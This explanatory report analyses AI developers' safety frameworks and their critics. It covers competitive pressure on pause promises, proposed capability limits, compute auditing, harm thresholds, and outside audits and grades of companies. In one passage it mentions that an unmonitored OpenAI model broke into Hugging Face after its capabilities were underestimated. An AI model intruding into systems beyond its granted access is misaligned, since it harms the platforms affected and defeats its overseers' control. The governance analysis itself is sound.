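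The power to amend can turn the milder problem into the harder one. Suppose a company loses 4 by openly breaking its promise, but only 1 by publishing a new version with a reasonable explanation. Each company will then amend and ship, even if it is certain its rival will wait. With these numbers, the public's anger at a broken promise hardly matters, because companies can amend the promise instead of breaking it.

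### Changing the costs

One remedy is to promise to wait only as long as the rival does. In the example, a company that ships first still loses 4 instead of 2, so neither wants to ship first. If one does anyway, the other can follow without breaking its word, and nobody has to wait alone and lose 10. Anthropic's current policy moves toward this by promising delays only in certain competitive situations, and so does OpenAI's provision for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release. But a single reckless company, even one that never promised anything, can free all the others from their promises.

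Companies could also agree on limits, which would give each more reason to expect the others to wait. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

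Their reasoning closely matches the example. They argue that without shared rules cautious developers will fall behind, and say that OpenAI bore "a real competitive cost" when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without those details, a developer has little new reason to be 75% sure of its rivals.

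Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. Lower scores are better, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they would help competitors. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss on OpenAI's private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems. A single number is attractive for an agreement because it leaves less room for interpretation than a collection of separate tests.

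Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers to rely more on that later stage, which Kaplan warns may be the more dangerous path. The Rupture Brief reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan uses. The difference comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining.

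The scores are not comparable between companies either. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a limit of 0.70 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Each developer would also be scoring itself on text that nobody else can see, so the original objection to the frameworks would still apply. An outside body could hold a common test text, but this would not reveal gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions.

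Evaluators might instead check how a company uses its computers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log all their computing work and disclose how much of it goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that estimate holds, rivals could detect a large breach of an agreed slowdown, though perhaps not a small one.

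Outside enforcement would work even between companies that do not trust each other, if the penalty exceeded what a company would lose by waiting alone. It would also take away companies' power to amend the rules, which may matter more than the size of the penalty. Gallagher compares AI with financial reporting in the United States, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies do not write the rules they are audited against. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which a government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Legislators would not write the technical standards under either model, which addresses the worry that they would write bad ones into law. Hermle and Leicht warn against the easier course of turning existing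 frameworks into law, because legislators would then start from a text that the companies had drafted.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, had also asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The request suggests they were not confident that each company could hold back on its own.

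### How much lost trust costs

Defenders can accept the rest of the example but dispute the figure of 4 for the loss from breaking a promise. A developer that abandons a promise may lose researchers it can't replace, customers who handle sensitive data and the goodwill of officials who could regulate it. These losses need not exceed 10 to have an effect. If they came to 8, a company would lose less by waiting once it was just 25% sure that its rival would wait. Reputation and agreements between companies would then reinforce each other. Pachocki expects developers to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

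Critics can reply that the relevant consequences are those of amending a rule, which are probably milder than those of breaking it. An employee who would resign over a broken promise may stay if the company carefully explains why the old rule was a mistake, and sometimes the explanation will be correct.

The strongest test would be a case where a model reaches a threshold after a rival has shipped something comparable, no law requires the developer to wait, and the developer is free to change its rule. If it waits anyway, or changes the rule and then loses so many staff or customers that it restores the promise, the defenders are right that losing trust hurts a developer enough to constrain it. The critics are right if it changes the rule and loses little. A delay while rivals are also waiting is much weaker evidence, because both sides would expect it. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned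 AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay that could become a partial test if a competitor pulls ahead in the meantime.

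## The case that catastrophe thresholds leave serious harm unaddressed

A developer could keep every promise in its safety framework and still release a product that contributes to people's deaths, because the promises concern only extreme harm. This criticism would apply even if a government enforced every promise.

Critics have four complaints, and answering one may not answer the others. Some object that the frameworks omit whole kinds of harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has no thresholds for fraud, discrimination or a chatbot's influence on a distressed user. Others object that the thresholds are too high. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, but a cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals and killed 40 people would fall far below its harm threshold.

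Another complaint is that companies count harm by incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, uses a much lower figure, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Deaths that happen one at a time never reach that figure, however many there are.

The remaining objection concerns models below the capability thresholds. If a model's test scores stay below set levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. Fine-tuned versions of that model, which OpenAI trains further for a particular purpose, will ordinarily need no additional safety measures either. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned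 models. A defender can reply that a model too weak to help with a catastrophe needs no safeguards against helping with one, which is right if the company has judged the model correctly. But Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Critics also make the charge in weaker and stronger forms, which explains some of the disagreement. A framework does not cover a harm if it has no rule about that harm. It permits a release if the release satisfies the framework's relevant rule, and encourages one only if it gives someone a reason to go ahead that they would otherwise lack. A hospital's fire plan does not cover infections, but nobody would say the hospital permits them, because it has other rules for them. Likewise, leaving fraud out of a framework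 amounts to permitting it only if the company has no other effective rule against it.

### How much OpenAI's framework requires

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the strongest charge in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined which risks the April 2025 framework covers and how firmly it directs the people who apply it. They used affordance theory, which studies how objects make some actions easy and others hard. On their scale, a document can allow, encourage, request or demand an action, in increasing order of force, and only a demand leaves no way around it. A document can also discourage or refuse an action.

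They took their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 categories. The table shows how they graded OpenAI's framework against that list.

| What the framework does, in their terms | Number of categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Demands evaluation | 0 | None |
| Requests some evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; dangerous capabilities; failures of governance |
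| Requests some research | 3 | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; lack of robustness; competition between developers |
| Only allows evaluation | 18 | Discrimination; loss of privacy; false information; fraud and targeted manipulation; overreliance and unsafe use; environmental harm |

On this basis they conclude that OpenAI does not prioritize evaluating 21 of the 24 categories. That number depends heavily on how the repository divides the risks. Biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking all fall into one category, while self-improvement accounts for the other two that OpenAI evaluates, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI examines only an eighth of the danger. But even within the covered categories, the framework calls for no tests of whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

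OpenAI can also do a good deal of testing under a framework that "only allows" it. Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for problems including bias, hallucinations and disallowed content, though the framework did not require it. The most useful reading of the complaint is that OpenAI may test for these lesser harms, but its framework gives no safeguard guidelines for them and does not specify what result would stop a release.

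Coggins and colleagues give two reasons for placing nothing at the "demand" level. The framework is materially only a PDF file, and the chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group, controls the resources for testing and can decide without the group. The first reason would apply to any company policy, so that part of the finding repeats the objection that companies cannot bind themselves. They also apply it inconsistently. They grade the clause that stops the advisory group from blocking the leadership as a refusal, the counterpart of a demand, but if being only a PDF rules out demands, it should rule out refusals too.

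Their objection to the chief executive's power to reject the group's advice is stronger, because the only check on that power is the board, which failed to remove Altman in 2023. They also say that Altman helps lead the board's safety committee, but their source is the committee's founding announcement from 2024, and he left the committee later that year. Defenders can answer that someone has to make the final decision, and that rejecting advice doesn't mean setting the framework aside. The difference may be small, though, because the chief executive also decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

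The paper's boldest finding is that the framework encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capability for severe harm. OpenAI had released o1 after grading it medium for persuasion and for biological and chemical risks. In April 2025 it deleted the labels "low" and "medium", saying they had played no operational part in its work. Coggins and colleagues read the deletion as encouragement to deploy medium-capability models.

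OpenAI's 2025 framework permits the release of models with medium capability, but saying it encourages their release is too strong. The 2023 framework already let OpenAI deploy a model that was graded medium with safeguards in place, so removing the medium grade in 2025 created no new permission or reason to release one. Medium capability also does not mean a moderate chance of catastrophe. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 framework that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. However, outsiders can no longer learn from a medium grade that a model is partway to the level at which OpenAI would have to act.

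The paper covers one document from one company, as its authors acknowledge, and OpenAI has since begun to rewrite that document. Google DeepMind has gone further in addressing the objections about scale and about weaker models. In an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner. It also says that it applies safeguards before models reach its main thresholds. A developer can evidently add a lower tier without abandoning the higher one, though the announcement is not evidence of how well either tier works.

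### The removal of persuasion

When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion risk in April 2025, its recent models had already reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rule, OpenAI could not have released a model rated one level higher unless safeguards lowered its rating.

OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work with C2PA, an industry coalition that develops ways to show where digital content came from, and to its support for state legislation on the same subject. It also promised to keep studying how models affect users' emotional well-being.

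Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks less priority just as their systems were getting close to posing them. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children. Her point applies to any threshold based on the number of victims, since OpenAI's scale gives almost no weight to a harm to one person, however severe. The blogger thezvi argued that such a framework is meant to track risks long before they become problems.

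The best defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, because it is hard to test for before release and much more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found, for example, that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold for persuasiveness alone would catch those conversations as well as propaganda. Even thezvi partly defends leaving out harms that society can deal with once they have started.

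Other developers have since weakened the claim that persuasion does not suit a threshold. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, though only where the expected harm is severe in scale. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. Both companies judged the risk definable enough to include, although including it does not show that their tests work.

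OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its document for regulators. It called its approach exploratory, described no graded levels for the risk, and favored monitoring after release over testing before it. The document's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, none of which resembles a chatbot encouraging one user's delusions.

### Deaths that happen one at a time

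Suppose a billion people use a product that contributes to one death per million users each year, or 1,000 deaths a year. Each death is a separate incident, so none would meet a threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident, however many accumulate. An attack that killed 60 people at once would meet it, although the product contributes to more than 16 times as many deaths every year.

The Preparedness Framework does not mention single incidents, so its "thousands" of deaths could include deaths spread over several years. But OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is immediate or cannot feasibly be remedied. A company could argue that it can remedy gradual harm by changing the product after the first deaths.

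Much also depends on what "contributes to" means. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, counted only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that this wording can overlook indirect and contributing causes. She is writing about catastrophes, but the objection also applies to single deaths. A suicide usually has several causes, and a chatbot might be one of them without being the decisive one. Kasirzadeh also asks what justifies any particular number of deaths as a threshold, and warns that a company could argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules.

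Defenders can fairly ask that lives saved be counted too. If the same product prompted two users per million to see a doctor in time to save their lives, it would prevent more deaths than it contributed to. They can also argue that testing before release is poorly suited to detecting such a rare harm. In a year-long trial with 10,000 users, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01, so no deaths would occur in about 99 of 100 such trials. The pattern would appear only after release, when the company could still correct the product.

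This is a good reason not to simply lower the number of deaths in a release threshold, but a much weaker reason to have no threshold for dispersed harm. Before release, a developer could measure how often a model responds dangerously to simulated users in a crisis. It could also commit to withdrawing a feature after release if the estimated death rate passed a stated level. OpenAI's published thresholds include no such rate.

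### Individual risk and established safety standards

Safety engineers distinguish individual risk, the probability that a given person will die in a year, from societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. A threshold of thousands of deaths addresses only societal risk. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, and argue that democracies have used both concepts to decide how safe a technology must be.

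In the example of the billion users, each user's individual risk is one in a million a year. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. A limit on individual risk would therefore not automatically rule out the product, but it would require someone to calculate that risk.

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that they adopt the vocabulary of safety engineering while loosening its meaning. In the established approach, public institutions first decide how much risk society will tolerate from a particular use of a technology, and engineers derive a threshold from that decision. The developer then presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets the threshold in a defined setting.

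Engineers can put numbers on such a threshold. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, sets how often a safety function may fail when needed. Level 2 allows between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and level 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk has no comparable figure. Khlaaf and West also criticise Google DeepMind for treating a safety case as a source of targets, when its purpose is to show that a system meets an existing target. In their view, companies have taken a decision about acceptable deaths that belongs to the public.

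Their main concern is military use. They fear that officials will hear familiar terms such as "safety case" and approve systems that have never met the usual standards. They also fear that weaker military standards could then spread to civilian systems. For civilian products, this is more a warning than a demonstrated effect.

A defender's best reply is that failure rates suit components with a defined job, such as a valve that has to close. A general-purpose model has no single job, and the attackers whom a biological threshold is meant to stop are trying to make its safeguards fail. Because those attackers adapt, past failure rates are a poor guide to what they will do. Frameworks also leave existing rules for aircraft or medical devices in place for products built on a model. Khlaaf and West would agree that engineers can judge safety only for a particular use. But if so, the uses with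 no established standard are the most exposed, and open-ended conversation with a chatbot is an obvious candidate.

### Smaller harms that accumulate

Lesser harms are bad in themselves, but Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that they can also lead to catastrophe. She contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a very advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster, with an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies, political institutions and public trust. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

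Her thought experiment is set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments preoccupied with their own crises cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each earlier problem looked survivable alone, but together they left societies without the means to recover.

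Kasirzadeh argues that lesser harms can use up society's capacity to correct harm. If this is right, it undermines the main reason for treating catastrophe separately, which is that society can correct lesser harms afterwards.

She considers two objections. The first is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody can predict how so many small effects will interact. She replies that this complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations.

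The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Societies also respond to smaller harms, sometimes by becoming more resilient, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. Whether the damage outpaces the recoveries is an empirical question that a thought experiment cannot settle. A defender of the thresholds can add that an enormous cyberattack triggers the collapse, and existing frameworks already cover such attacks. That reply only partly works, because a society that is weakened enough might collapse after an attack too small to reach any threshold.

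Lower thresholds at individual companies would not solve this problem, since no developer can see the combined effect of everyone's models. In her work on Anthropic's policy, Kasirzadeh notes that several models could together exceed a level of risk that each stays below, and that attackers can combine models that are safe separately. She proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need developers' data on harms far below the present thresholds.

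## What audits of the frameworks and of past promises have found

Outside researchers have mostly had to judge AI developers by what the companies publish. They can score how well those documents match the companies' promises, but they cannot inspect internal records as a financial auditor would. Their results bear on both objections to the frameworks, because they show how firmly companies have committed themselves and how well companies explain which harms they leave out.

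### The promises to the White House

Companies have had longer to keep their 2023 promises to the White House than the promises in their safety frameworks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, which were the original seven companies, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

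The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each of the 16 companies on them, which gave 480 scores. One indicator was whether a company's rewards for reporting security flaws covered its AI systems. A company earned the point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The promises were loose enough that they disagreed on the rest, about a quarter, which they settled with their co-authors.

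The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | The eight companies that make audio or visual models averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
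| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Attacking models to find flaws | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk in the commitment |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
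| Protecting model weights | 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The highest score, for marking AI-generated content, overstates the industry's performance because many companies earned full marks simply by not making audio or images. The lowest, for protecting model weights, is 17% in the paper's abstract, but that figure depends on how Palantir is scored. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, while the detailed scores give it all three. The result is poor either way, though a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights.

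Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. The average therefore means that companies documented about half of what they had promised, and they may have kept the rest without disclosing it.

The scoring could also be generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues came to question whether promises this broad are meaningful.

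The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The researchers doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. The scores support this explanation, since the six highest scorers were all early signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The only other early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later group's average. Signing early probably mattered much less than being a large developer of frontier models.

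### What the frameworks commit companies to

The White House promises set no thresholds, so they are only indirect evidence about the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks directly. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and later revised the paper. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

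Anthropic scored highest (34%), OpenAI second (33%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI means very little, since it would have disappeared if Anthropic had scored four points lower on governance.

One criterion, for example, is whether a company has stated the most harm it will accept in each area of risk. A description in words is enough. A researcher finds the relevant passages, chooses a score between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard), and records the reasons and a suggested improvement. Two colleagues then check that the scores are consistent across companies.

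Meta scored 75% on this criterion because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "severe harm" without defining it. xAI scored 50%. It gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but sets no tolerance for loss of control over an AI system.

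xAI's figure is far lower than OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths, so critics of high harm thresholds might expect xAI's framework to be the more protective of the two. But xAI scored only 5% for treating risks, the lowest of the twelve, and OpenAI scored 38%. Lowering a harm threshold achieves little if the company doesn't say what it will do to stay below it.

To meet a stricter criterion, a company must state a tolerance that combines severity with probability. It could write, for example, that it will accept less than a 1% chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve did anything like this, and the best score was 10%. This confirms across the industry what Collman and colleagues had found in five frameworks.

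#### Discretion and oversight

Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to phrases such as "may consider" than to firm promises. Most frameworks use such phrases for pausing development, the most expensive step. No company scored above 50% on that criterion. xAI, one of four companies that scored 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were unjustifiable. Coggins and colleagues used a different method to study OpenAI's framework alone and also found that it leaves the company's leaders a great deal of freedom.

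Few of the frameworks provide for anyone to check on those leaders. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, in which staff who do not manage a risk examine how well others manage it. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in any detail. Commitments to outside audits were more common, though often narrow.

All twelve companies scored zero on one more criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This gap is serious because an outside evaluation can't reassure the public much if the company can withhold unfavorable findings. Anthropic's arrangement for METR to publish its own risk assessments came after the researchers had finished scoring.

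#### Changes between versions

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments weaker or vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside experts would test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version says it "may" do so.

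Google DeepMind's framework had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated machine-learning research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, the company compared the acceleration with "historical rates" instead, replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and added a provision for weighing a model's risk against the risk from competitors' models.

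The researchers caution that a company can simplify its text without becoming less careful, and that some of the original commitments may have been badly designed. But neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether these explanations apply. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and did explain its reasons at length. Its 34% score is for an earlier version of its policy, which still contained that promise.

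#### Reasons for leaving risks out

On the objection about scope, the study also found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, scored above 10% for explaining why they exclude particular risks. Nine companies scored zero for looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and the others scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did include a workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk.

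A narrow scope may still be right, but most companies have not written down why they chose theirs. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether a company left out a harm because other rules deal with it, because it could not test for it, or because including it would have been inconvenient.

#### How to read the low scores

The researchers chose a deliberately demanding standard from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and some of the methods it calls for may not yet exist for AI. A score of 34% therefore shouldn't be read as a failing exam grade. To see what companies could already do, the researchers combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, three times the median.

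This partly weakens the excuse that better commitments are impossible. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Some of these companies may never build a model that triggers their promises, which makes the promises easy to make. G42 received some of the highest governance scores, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

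Companies have the most room to improve in governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75% and the median company 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, and AI developers could copy them without waiting for scientific advances. Even the imaginary framework scored only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps partly because nobody yet knows how to do it well.

The scores also cannot show whether a company keeps its commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The scores don't measure quality either, so a company could score well for describing its capability thresholds clearly even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model.

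### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026 with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

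Anthropic received the highest grade, but it was only a C+. The table lists the most relevant grades alongside the scores from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed earlier versions of some of the frameworks.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Index grade for safety frameworks | Index grade for current harms | Index grade overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B- | C+ |
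| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F | F |

The two assessments broadly agree on which companies lead. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published framework, got better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, which have one. Nine companies are too few to establish a pattern, though the result fits the critics' claim that a framework for extreme risks is a poor guide to how a company handles ordinary ones.

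The grades for current harms are a rough guide. They rely heavily on standard safety tests, along with indicators such as privacy, known incidents and military use. One reviewer called this "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the Future of Life Institute agrees that the assessment probably understates the problem. The institute finds some harms difficult to measure or attribute, including self-harm, wrongful deaths and psychosis associated with AI.

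The reviewers were harshest about companies' plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, on which no company scored above a D+. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. They said this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding about pause promises is more informative than the letter grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

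Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Less concerned reviewers might have given higher grades for the same evidence. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

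Between the two editions, OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C and xAI's from a D to an F. But the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military work. Some of the decline may reflect the new indicators.

The institute hopes that public grades will shame companies into doing better. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and cited the growing number of companies that answer it. But answering a survey takes very little effort, and xAI, which had responded for every earlier edition, did not respond this time.

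### Measuring what the promises changed

None of these audits compares what a company did with what it would have done without its promise. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments reported what their models could do, for example, but a company that sells a model would want to advertise the model's abilities anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether it has changed their behaviour.

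*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. If these auditors can read internal records, they could establish whether a company ran a test when it said it would. They would still not know whether the company would have run the test without a framework.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the risks a framework covers with those it leaves out. They would need two fixed sets of test conversations, one with requests for help making a biological weapon and one with simulated users in a mental health crisis. Independent testers would run both sets on the models a company released before and after it adopted its framework, with the filters each model had at release. They would do the same, over the same period, for a company with no framework.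 The figures below are invented.

| | Weapons requests blocked | Crisis conversations handled safely | Extra gain on weapons, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company with a framework** | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 65% | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| **Company without one** | From 40% to 60% | From 45% to 60% | 20 − 15 = 5 |

Subtracting the gain on crisis conversations removes the effect of the company getting better at safety in general. Subtracting the other company's 5 points removes the effect of the industry becoming more worried about weapons. The remaining 20 points are the estimated effect of the framework.

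The estimate would be too high if the company adopted its framework because it already planned to strengthen its protections against weapons. It would be too low if the other company copied those protections, as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts. A framework might also draw staff away from work on crisis conversations, which would make its effect on weapons protections look larger than it was. Researchers should therefore report the gains on weapons and on crisis conversations separately. The gain on crisis conversations would help test whether focusing on catastrophe weakens protections against lesser harms.

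OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, which allows a similar test in reverse. If tracking a risk makes a difference, OpenAI's protections against persuasion should since have fallen behind its protections against biological weapons. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months later, so its protections against manipulation should have strengthened relative to those against biological weapons.

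To find out whether a framework changes release decisions, which test conversations cannot show, evaluators inside a company could record the planned launch date and safeguards before the framework review begins, then compare them with what the company ships. This comparison would still miss part of the effect, because staff who expect a strict review will account for it in their first plan.

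## Cases where a developer delayed or restricted a model

Nobody outside the companies has a record of why developers have held back models so far. Outsiders have to rely on announcements, policy texts and dates, so they can attribute a delay to a framework when the company had other reasons for it.

A decision to delay or restrict a model, however sensible, is good evidence that frameworks constrain developers only if it meets three conditions. The developer must have given up something substantial, since developers may take precautions that sacrifice little even without a rule. The framework must have required the decision, since otherwise the developer was using its own judgement and could have decided differently. And no other pressure, such as the threat of government action, should explain the decision equally well.

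| Decision | Cost | Did the framework call for it? | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Modest, with no known delay | Yes, but Anthropic had just narrowed the security requirement | Fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, both fairly weak |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | High | No | Publicity, liability, relations with the government |
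| Safeguards and delays for Astra, August to September 2026 | High, though the length of the release delay is unknown | Yes for the safeguards, doubtful for the pause in training | The Hugging Face incident, government pressure |
| Anthropic's pause on new releases and delay to training, November 2026 | Probably high | No | Critics, a new Congress, liability, the stock market listing |

In both cases where a framework required safeguards, the developer soon released the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and paused its new releases, though no framework required it to do either.

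### Claude Opus 4

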